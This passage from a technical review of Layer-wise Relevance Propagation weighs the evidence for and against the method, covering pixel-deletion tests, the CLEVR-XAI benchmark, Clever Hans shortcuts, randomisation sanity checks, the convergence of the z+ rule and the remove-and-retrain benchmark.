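Samek and colleagues ran the test on two convolutional networks that other researchers had trained, one to recognise objects using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the other to recognise 205 kinds of place using about 2.4 million photographs. Each network had five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of ImageNet, MIT Places, and SUN397, another collection of scenes.

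The researchers compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, using a random ordering as the baseline. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the size of its gradient. Deconvolution sends a signal backward through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. Each step of the test replaced a block of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, and 100 steps changed 15.7% of the image. The researchers repeated the test ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

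LRP had the largest area over the curve on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random ordering. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had trained on a different collection, which made its slopes unreliable on these pictures.

They also compared how well the heat-maps compressed, reasoning that a good heat-map contains little noise. For SUN397, the PNG files averaged 154 KB for LRP, 166 KB for deconvolution and 183 KB for sensitivity analysis. This is much weaker evidence than the deletion test, because a blank heat-map would compress best.

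The competing methods were easy to beat. Sensitivity analysis does not try to divide up the classifier's score, and Samek and colleagues say that it addresses a slightly different problem. A comparison with gradient×input would have been more informative, because LRP's basic rule gives the same relevance scores as that method in ReLU networks.

The study contains something close to that comparison. It tested the ε-rule with ε = 0.01, which is close to the basic rule, and with ε = 100, which is far from it. The larger value did much better. The journal version repeated the test with blocks from a single pixel to 19 by 19 pixels. The ε-rule came first at every size, and ε = 1 did better than much larger or smaller values. These results are better evidence that LRP's rules suppress gradient noise than the wins over the two rivals are.

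In another experiment, the area over the curve grew with a network's accuracy as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. This fits the idea that relevance reflects what a network has learned, though Samek and colleagues left studying the link to future research.

LRP's designers soon used the deletion test to choose rules as well as to evaluate them. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) plotted both curves for 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then used the area under the most-relevant-first curve to compare two ways of handling a normalisation layer. This is a sensible way to improve a method, but it gives LRP an advantage in later deletion tests, as in the cell-biology study.

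### Pictures with a known answer

Like other removal tests, the deletion test is weakened by running the network on pictures unlike those it trained on. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, avoided this problem by leaving the images unchanged and using a task in which they could work out where the evidence had to be.

The benchmark builds on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. It has 10,000 images, each showing between 3 and 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects vary in shape, colour, size and material, and often partly hide one another. A typical simple question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that generated the scene recorded which pixels belong to that sphere, and these pixels form the mask where relevance should fall. There are 39,761 simple questions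 about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve counting, comparison and spatial relations.

Unlike the background of an ordinary photograph, the grey surface holds no clue to the answer. The same picture also comes with several questions, so a method that always highlights every object will score badly.

The researchers trained a network that combines image features with an encoding of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then measured attributions in two ways:

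- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask.
- **Rank accuracy** looks at the highest-scoring pixels. If the mask covers 200 pixels, it is the share of the 200 top-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask.

The comparison covered ten methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from averaged gradients in the last convolutional layer. The table gives average scores for questions that the network answered correctly. The complex questions exclude counting questions, and each mask contains only the objects that its question singles out.

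| Method | Simple: mass | Simple: rank | Complex: mass | Complex: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

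LRP led because it better distinguished the right object from the other objects in the scene. When the mask included every object, integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.97 and LRP 0.96, so both methods assigned almost no relevance to the background.

Because the network may have used something other than the target object, Arras, Osman and Samek also tested LRP on questions about colour, which can only be answered by looking at the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on those was 0.87, close to its overall figure. It rose to 0.90 on simple questions that the network answered with extremely high confidence, which fits their suggestion that some of the relevance outside the mask comes from the network's uncertainty and not from errors by LRP.

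The absolute scores need more caution. Before measuring, the researchers combined each pixel's three colour values into one positive number, and for mass accuracy they squared the values. This gives large values extra weight, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the raw relevance fell on the object.

They also tuned every method on the simple questions and reported the best variant, and the choice of variant mattered a great deal. With a black baseline image, both scores for integrated gradients fell to 0.27. LRP did best with the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers and the zᴮ-rule at the input, and very poorly with the ε-rule (ε = 0.001) in every layer. People who apply LRP to real photographs have no masks to help them choose the rules. The results on complex questions partly answer this concern, because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on the simple questions and LRP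 still came first.

The benchmark therefore supports a particular set of rules more than LRP in general. Critics also attack those rules most, for reasons the next section explains. Arras, Osman and Samek saw no sign of the critics' problem in their 12-layer network but acknowledged that it might matter in much deeper ones. Their ranking also conflicts with the results of the parameter-randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passes and guided backpropagation fails.

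### Horses recognised by a source tag

The best-known evidence cited by defenders of LRP comes from a classifier that had learned to rely on a spurious cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image with hand-designed statistics and then takes a weighted sum. LRP has rules for both models. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision (a standard accuracy measure) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

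In the heat-maps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was concentrated in the lower left corner, on a small line of text that named the picture's source. The researchers checked the data and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The collection had been in use for almost a decade, and nobody had reported the problem.

When they then removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

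Checking heat-maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them automatically. It shrinks the heat-maps for a class to a common size, such as 20 by 20, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. In the Fisher vector model's heat-maps for horses, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show-jumping courses.

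SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at their borders. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People who had looked through heat-maps for all 20 classes had missed the shortcut.

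The same study applied LRP to networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, relevance moved away from the flippers during training and onto a few high-scoring switches. Recordings of the games showed that this was because the network scored endlessly by nudging the table and never used the flippers. In Breakout, relevance settled first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the gaps at the sides of the wall, as the network learned to tunnel through and bounce the ball behind the bricks. Gradient maps did not highlight the tunnels, so they would not have revealed this change. The evidence is weaker here than for the horse pictures, because the researchers checked these cases against recorded play and did not edit the game screens to test how the networks would respond.

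In the horse example, the hypothesis came from LRP and the editing confirmed it. The edits would have been just as convincing if someone had noticed the tags by chance, but in almost a decade no one had. LRP can therefore reveal a true and unexpected fact about a model. But a handful of confirmed shortcuts doesn't show how often its heat-maps highlight something that doesn't matter, or how many shortcuts it misses.

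Some of the researchers also described its practical use this way. In SUTD's *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?*, a university news article, Alexander Binder said such explanations can help people remove misleading artefacts from a dataset and decide which further examples to label. In that role, a false lead wastes some time but does little harm, since an edit will expose it.

Later work found shortcuts in other kinds of models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat-maps with pixel-level labels and found at least some shortcut use in every anomaly detector it examined. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used methods built on LRP to show that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels.

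### Vision tests in 2025 and 2026

LRP still does well in some recent comparisons. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared attribution methods after modifying their attributions to guarantee stability under small changes to the image. When the methods scored input pixels, deleting the regions ranked highest by LRP and by RISE, a method based on masking, caused the steepest initial drop in the classifier's confidence. These two methods also had the best overall balance of stability, faithfulness and accuracy in locating objects.

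Newer methods have outperformed LRP in other tests. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) ran the deletion test in both orders on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches (196 in this case) and process them much as a language model processes tokens. LRP scored 0.340 on ImageNet, measured by the area between the two curves. It beat attention rollout (0.269), which combines the model's attention weights across layers, but trailed AGCAM (0.369) and the study's own method, BiCAM (0.382). AGCAM's most-relevant-first curve was steeper than BiCAM's, so AGCAM would have ranked first if the study had used only that order.

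*MambaLIFT* (2026) tested a vision model based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Its new method beat MambaLRP, the version of LRP made for such models, in a deletion test that replaced pixels with the average colour in 1,000 images. The study had chosen its settings beforehand on other images, a safeguard that CLEVR-XAI lacked for its simple questions. But the replacement colour can affect such rankings, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found the deletion test too dependent on it to be reliable.

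Both newer methods performed best in studies by their own designers, as LRP had in 2015, so the results may be somewhat biased towards the designers' methods. A broader comparison, *HiLRP* (2026), covered 14 methods and 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. It proposes a new version of LRP as the remedy. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which uses the rank accuracy measure from CLEVR-XAI, found no consistent improvement with larger models.

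## The case against the rules: explanations that barely depend on the decision

LRP ranked first on CLEVR-XAI using the z⁺-rule in its hidden layers, the rule critics object to most. They argue that its heat-maps can highlight the right object and still barely depend on the network's answer. Their case began with a test that requires neither masks nor deleted pixels.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

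Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers makes its answers useless, so an attribution that depends on what the network learned should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based the parameter-randomisation test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the cascading version, they randomised the top layer, then the top two, and so on down to the input. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest. After each step, they compared the new heat-map with the original.

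They used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps.

The researchers tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and small networks that recognise digits or clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, but guided backpropagation barely did. Gradient×input gave a mixed result. A bird's outline stayed visible in the heat-map after several blocks of layers had random weights, because multiplying by the input copies the picture onto the map whatever the gradient is. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

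Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some of these heat-maps. They concluded that methods that fail the test cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its errors. They did not test LRP itself, and mentioned the ε-rule only as a close relative of gradient×input.

### How positive shares wash out the decision

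Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP in 2020 and found that several of its rules failed. They also found a mathematical reason.

The z⁺-rule divides a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions, so the shares are never negative and add up to 1. A layer's shares form a matrix Z, with a column for each neuron above and a row for each unit below. Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying by that matrix, so for a network with n layers:

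R(input) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · R(output)

Suppose every layer has two units and relevance is divided in the same proportions at each layer. The first upper unit, A, sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second. The other upper unit, B, sends 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Suppose also that the "cat" logit puts all its relevance on A and the "dog" logit puts all of it on B. The table shows how a relevance of 1 ends up divided between the two inputs.

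| Layers below A and B | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Gap in the first input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |

With one layer, the two maps disagree about which input matters more. With four, they are almost the same.

Geometrically, each column of the product is an arrow from the origin, and the arrows enclose a cone. Because no number is negative, the cone lies within one quarter of the plane. Multiplying by another layer's matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones in positive amounts. Each mixture lies between the arrows it came from, so the cone shrinks. In this example, it is 33 degrees wide with one layer and less than 1 degree wide with four.

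Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, one whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Once the product has rank 1, the relevance arriving from the top can change only the scale of the heat-map, not its pattern. People usually rescale heat-maps before viewing them, which removes that difference too. The pattern still depends on the image and the lower layers, which is why the maps look sensible.

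The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so experiments are needed to tell whether real networks are deep enough. Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer classifier with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. All results came from 200 validation images.

One experiment kept the network fixed and changed only the logit to be explained. On VGG-16, the z⁺-rule's heat-maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph looked identical. After both maps were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the absolute differences between them summed to 0.000371 (the L1-norm). Across the test images, the methods that converge gave nearly the same map for the correct class and a random one, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. For the other methods, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

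They also measured the shrinking cone directly. For each image, they placed five random sets of relevance scores on an upper layer and passed each set down to the input. They measured how closely pairs of results aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. On both large networks, every rule they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99 somewhere on the way down, although one setting of the αβ-rule (α = 5, β = 4) converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

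These findings are more damaging than a failed randomisation test because they show that the top layers of an intact network, which determine which class the network predicts, have almost no influence on the pattern.

### What escapes, and how much mixed rules repair

The basic rule avoids this problem because it gives the same scores as gradient×input, and its shares can be negative. Suppose neuron A sends 1.5 times its relevance to the first unit below and −0.5 times to the second, while B does the reverse. Starting with a relevance of 1 on either A or B, one layer gives the maps (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and four such layers give (8.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 8.5). The two explanations become more different, but their scores also grow far beyond the starting relevance of 1, a small example of the noise that led practitioners away from this rule.

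DeepLIFT avoids this convergence for a related reason. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, such as a blurred image, and passes back shares of the difference. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but lets each contribute to the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed that exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that explanations from DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave gradients unmodified change when the weights are randomised.

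A rule can assign negative shares and still converge. The αβ-rule assigns them whenever β is above zero, yet it converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With large enough α and β it stops converging, but its maps become noisy. The γ-rule with a small γ also keeps some negative shares, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, but it might still converge as the αβ-rule did.

The usual recipe, which applies the basic rule near the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, partly fixes the problem. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers at the top, the heat-maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights. But the improvement was coarse, because convergence starts again once relevance enters the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, compare the result to a grid. If the last convolutional layer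 has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above can brighten or dim each of the 64 squares but cannot change which details stand out within a square.

This may be enough to tell a dog on the left from a cat on the right, but it can't show whether the network recognised the dog by its ears or its fur if both fall in the same square. On ResNet-50 the recipe did not prevent the collapse at all. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few overlapping filters can mix relevance from the whole picture.

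Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because standard datasets contain only one class of object per image, and because people tend to blame the network for a strange heat-map. They also accept that the problem may be harmless in some uses. For example, local features can be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

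### The reply: random layers leave much of the network intact

Several of LRP's designers responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which starts from a conflict between two tests. In the first, they used blurred patches to cover the regions each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet images, then measured how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. The order was nearly reversed in the second, the randomisation test.

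They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. SSIM includes this factor, where σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ²_A + σ²_B + C)

Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced noise without using the network at all would therefore get an excellent score. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, gradient methods may score well partly because they are noisy.

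Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heat-map should stay partly the same when a network's weights are randomised from the top layer down, because much of the network is unchanged. If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. In VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, outlines remained relevant and smooth areas such as water and grass did not become so.

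Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron has two equal-sized groups of inputs, all with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By the paper's theorem, if the stronger group's total is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing it.

Skip connections preserve even more. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values. They used LRP to separate the relevance that passed through the random layer, which changed a lot, from the relevance that went around it, which hardly changed. A similar heat-map was the correct result because the output changed little.

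Other work supports their caution about the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data. They trained models on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

This reply is a sound objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that new weights should alter an explanation, and they accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether it changes. Their argument also makes the basic rule's success less convincing, since noise may account for some of it.

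It does not answer the rank-1 argument. In the cat and dog experiment, the weights and activations were the same for both maps, and only the logit being explained differed. The two logits may well draw on many of the same features, but that would explain some overlap, not a difference as small as 0.000371. The objection to SSIM doesn't apply to that difference or to the cosine similarities either.

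The blurring test cannot rule out the problem, because one object dominates most ImageNet photographs. A heat-map that highlights this object regardless of which class is being explained will do well when researchers blur its top regions. Guided backpropagation does well on the test even though its heat-maps change very little when the network's weights are randomized, which suggests that this happens. The VGG-16 examples also used a mixture of the γ-rule and the basic rule, so they are not evidence for the z⁺-rule on its own.

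*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025), a later paper co-written by one of LRP's designers, also writes LRP as a product of matrices and derives limits on how large the scores can become. The limit for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer, but the limit for the αβ-rule doesn't depend on their size. For instance, doubling every weight in a layer doubles the gradient but leaves each input's share of the positive contributions unchanged. The paper presents this as robustness and uses it to explain why LRP reacts so little to random weights.

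That is only part of an explanation, because random weights differ from trained ones in pattern as well as size, and a limit on the size of the scores doesn't explain why the pattern of a heat-map should stay the same. The limit is also very loose when β is above zero. With α = 2 and β = 1 in a 16-layer network, it allows the scores to range over about 3 billion times the relevance at the output.

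Some researchers average heat-maps over many slightly altered copies of an image, and Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan mainly wanted to know how many copies this takes. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the heat-maps for two separate sets of 25 to 100 copies and measured the gap between the averages. After they rescaled the maps to a common size, the gap for the gradient was 2.1 to 5.1 times the gap for the z⁺-rule, depending on the network. The γ-rule had a larger gap than the gradient on one network, a vision transformer. Stable averages save computing time, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every copy would have no gap.

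### The right object, for the wrong answer

CLEVR-XAI seemed to provide better evidence for the z⁺-rule, since its scenes contain several objects and the rule's heat-maps highlighted the right one. To check this, Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network on CLEVR, reaching 93.47% accuracy. They then compared 1,000 heat-maps for the correct answer with heat-maps for a wrong answer of the same type, and with heat-maps for a different question about the same scene.

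The relevance map looked the same when it was computed for a wrong answer, such as "sphere" when the network had answered "cube". Changing the question did move the relevance to other objects, because the network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid of image features. Positions that match the question become more active at that point, well below the final layers, and the z⁺-rule picks up those activations.

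The z⁺-rule therefore did locate the object that the question was about, as the benchmark found, but it did not show what about that object had led the network to its answer. Some similarity between the maps is reasonable, because the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" are likely to lie on the same pixels, but a useful explanation would distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Sixt and Landgraf add that someone could retrain the final layers to answer "sphere" whenever the object was a cube, and the heat-map would not reveal the change.

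### Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rules?

Defenders can also appeal to deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the z⁺-rule by expanding each neuron's relevance around a root point, where that relevance is zero. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the derivation does not meet the conditions of the theorem it relies on.

A ReLU network is linear only within regions where the same neurons stay on. A first-order expansion is exact if the reference point lies in the same region as the input, but the slopes may be quite different in another region. In the earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), the output at the input (1, 2) is 2. At the reference point (0, 1), the second neuron is off, the output is 1, and both slopes are 1. Each input differs from its reference value by 1, so the expansion predicts a difference of 2 in the output, but the true difference is 1.

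These regions can be tiny, because their number can grow exponentially with depth. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid this problem by treating one neuron at a time. But a hidden neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that the permitted region for its root point is never larger than the region set by those layers. Working layer by layer therefore doesn't widen the choice of root points. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative to guarantee a root at zero, but that doesn't help either. A neuron with a bias of −1 is off when all its inputs are zero, so its slope there is zero and the point lies in a different region from inputs that turn the neuron on.

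Even root points within the right region leave a dilemma. Suppose a neuron's relevance is R(a) = g · (a − ã), where a is an activation in the layer below, g is a slope, and ã is the root point. To pass relevance further down the network, the method needs the slope of R with respect to a.

- **If the root is constant**, the slope is simply g. Repeating this through all the layers gives the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, which is gradient×input when the root is zero. The method then has all the instability that it was meant to cure.
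- **If the root depends on the input**, the slope also depends on how the root moves. Take a = 4 and a root of 2. The rule "always use 2" and the rule "use half of a" pick the same root and assign the same relevance, 2g. But the first passes down a slope of g, and the second a slope of g/2.

There is no theoretical reason to prefer either of these rules. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of moving root could justify any explanation. Smooth activation functions would remove the regions, but each layer would then add a higher order of derivative, and nobody knows how such derivatives behave in long chains.

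In practice, deep Taylor decomposition avoids these calculations by treating everything above a neuron as constant. That can be accurate if the root stays in the input's region, but the method does not ensure that it does. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases. They calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs and compared the slopes at each root with those at the input. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the slopes matched for only 38.70% of the roots, and the other rules also fell short of the 100% that the theory requires. For 13.85% of the γ-rule's roots, the network gave the same output at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain the output.

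One small, untrained network is enough to show that the method does not enforce its own condition, but the percentages are weak evidence about trained classifiers. The z⁺-rule can still be a useful heuristic if experiments support it, even though its derivation fails. But the failure removes a reason to trust the rule where no experiment has checked it, and advocates had cited the theory for that purpose. Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2019 overview by LRP's designers that advises asking users what kind of explanation they find most understandable, which selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

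### Same function, different scores

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise the remaining objection, which doesn't depend on depth. They object that LRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two equivalent networks (with equal outputs for all inputs) receive the same attributions. The gradient satisfies this requirement because the chain rule yields the same slope however the computation is divided into steps. LRP calculates its shares from the intermediate sums, which can differ between equivalent networks.

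Their counterexample uses two small networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, both subtract 1 and x₂ from it (counting a negative x₂ as zero). When x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. The networks are therefore equivalent, and at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both give 1. The basic rule's scores for x₁ and x₂ depend on how one treats the bias of −1:

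| Treatment of the bias | Scores in f | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the shares | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Absorbs its own share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In f, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the last sum. If the rule leaves out the bias, it divides the output of 1 in proportion to these contributions, giving scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the bias has already reduced the first contribution to 2, so the scores are 2 and −1. If the rule assigns the bias its own share, both sets of scores equal gradient×input and no longer differ. For the basic rule, this counterexample therefore mainly shows the risk of leaving out biases.

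The z⁺-rule has the problem even without biases. It gave x₁ a third of the relevance in the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), which equals x₂ whenever the inputs aren't negative. It would give x₁ nothing in a network that outputs x₂ directly.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable because training can arrive at either set of weights, depending on the random starting point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that without implementation invariance, scores may carry information about a network's architecture. A defender of LRP can reply that people who hope to describe a network's mechanism want this information. Implementation invariance also can't sensibly apply to scores for internal units, because an equivalent network may have no matching units.

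The reply works only if differences in the scores reflect differences in the mechanism. In f and g they don't reliably do so, because a choice about bias can create or remove the differences in the scores. The z⁺-rule does worse on y = x₂, where two paths from x₁ cancel. The basic rule shows both paths, but the z⁺-rule shows only the positive one, so its score for x₁ describes neither the function nor the mechanism.

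LRP's users already work around its dependence on implementation. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each feature by fixed amounts once training is over. Users can merge these steps into the weights of a neighbouring layer without changing any output, and Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan assume that they do so before applying LRP. With an invariant method, merging would not change the scores. Merging gives researchers a common convention, but it fits poorly with the appeal to mechanism, because the network they trained performed the normalisation as a separate step.

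## The case against the tests: what removing inputs does and does not measure

LRP's defenders can answer objections to its rules by pointing to deletion tests, where its heat-maps do well when researchers remove the regions it ranks highest. Critics doubt that these results settle much. A deletion test runs the network on damaged inputs, and the result depends on how the experimenter damages them. The test can also mislead when an input repeats the same evidence, because deleting one copy may barely change the output even if the network uses that evidence. These problems affect tests of every attribution method, and they cast as much doubt on LRP's poor results as on its good ones.

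### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture

A classifier's score may drop after a deletion because the deleted pixels mattered, or because the network performs poorly on pictures with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the evidence, and the original network failed mainly because of distribution shift, the mismatch between the photographs it was trained on and those it was tested on.

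Hooker and colleagues designed a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain) to take distribution shift out of the deletion test:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

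The lower the accuracy of the networks retrained after deletion, the better the attribution had identified informative pixels. The study used ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs. Without retraining, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all seemed to work, because deleting their top-ranked pixels quickly lowered accuracy. After retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking on every collection and at every level of deletion. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat the random ranking. The study did not test LRP, but its results make a steep deletion curve much weaker evidence for any method.

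### Retraining tests a different network

ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing reference images for attributions, instead treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

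The ROAR paper illustrates the difference with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues deleted features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be deleted. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

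Judging by the formula for the data, the original model probably did rely on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain the same random noise in different amounts, so a linear model can use the uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the others. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal, and deleting the noise feature ruins its answers. If the original model worked this way, the ordinary deletion test correctly showed that it used the 12 features, and ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could do without them.

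Features of this kind are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that LRP, Shapley values and pixel flipping itself all give them importance although they have no statistical association with the target. Giving them importance is right for someone who wants to know what the network used, but it would mislead a doctor who reads a heat-map as showing where the disease is.

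*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the original network never had. If a method deleted exactly the bird from each photograph, it would leave a bird-shaped hole, and the new network might recognise the species from the hole's outline.

The shape of the deleted area also affects retrained accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. They then blurred the heat-maps from several attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78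 of 81 on a variant called ROAD. LRP's z⁺-rule also produces smoother heat-maps than the gradient, so a benchmark biased towards smooth heat-maps would favour it whether or not it was more faithful.

### Training a model to accept missing words

ROAR takes a lot of compute even for image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, which would be impractical with a large language model. Training one model to handle missing words from the start, then testing that same model, takes less compute.

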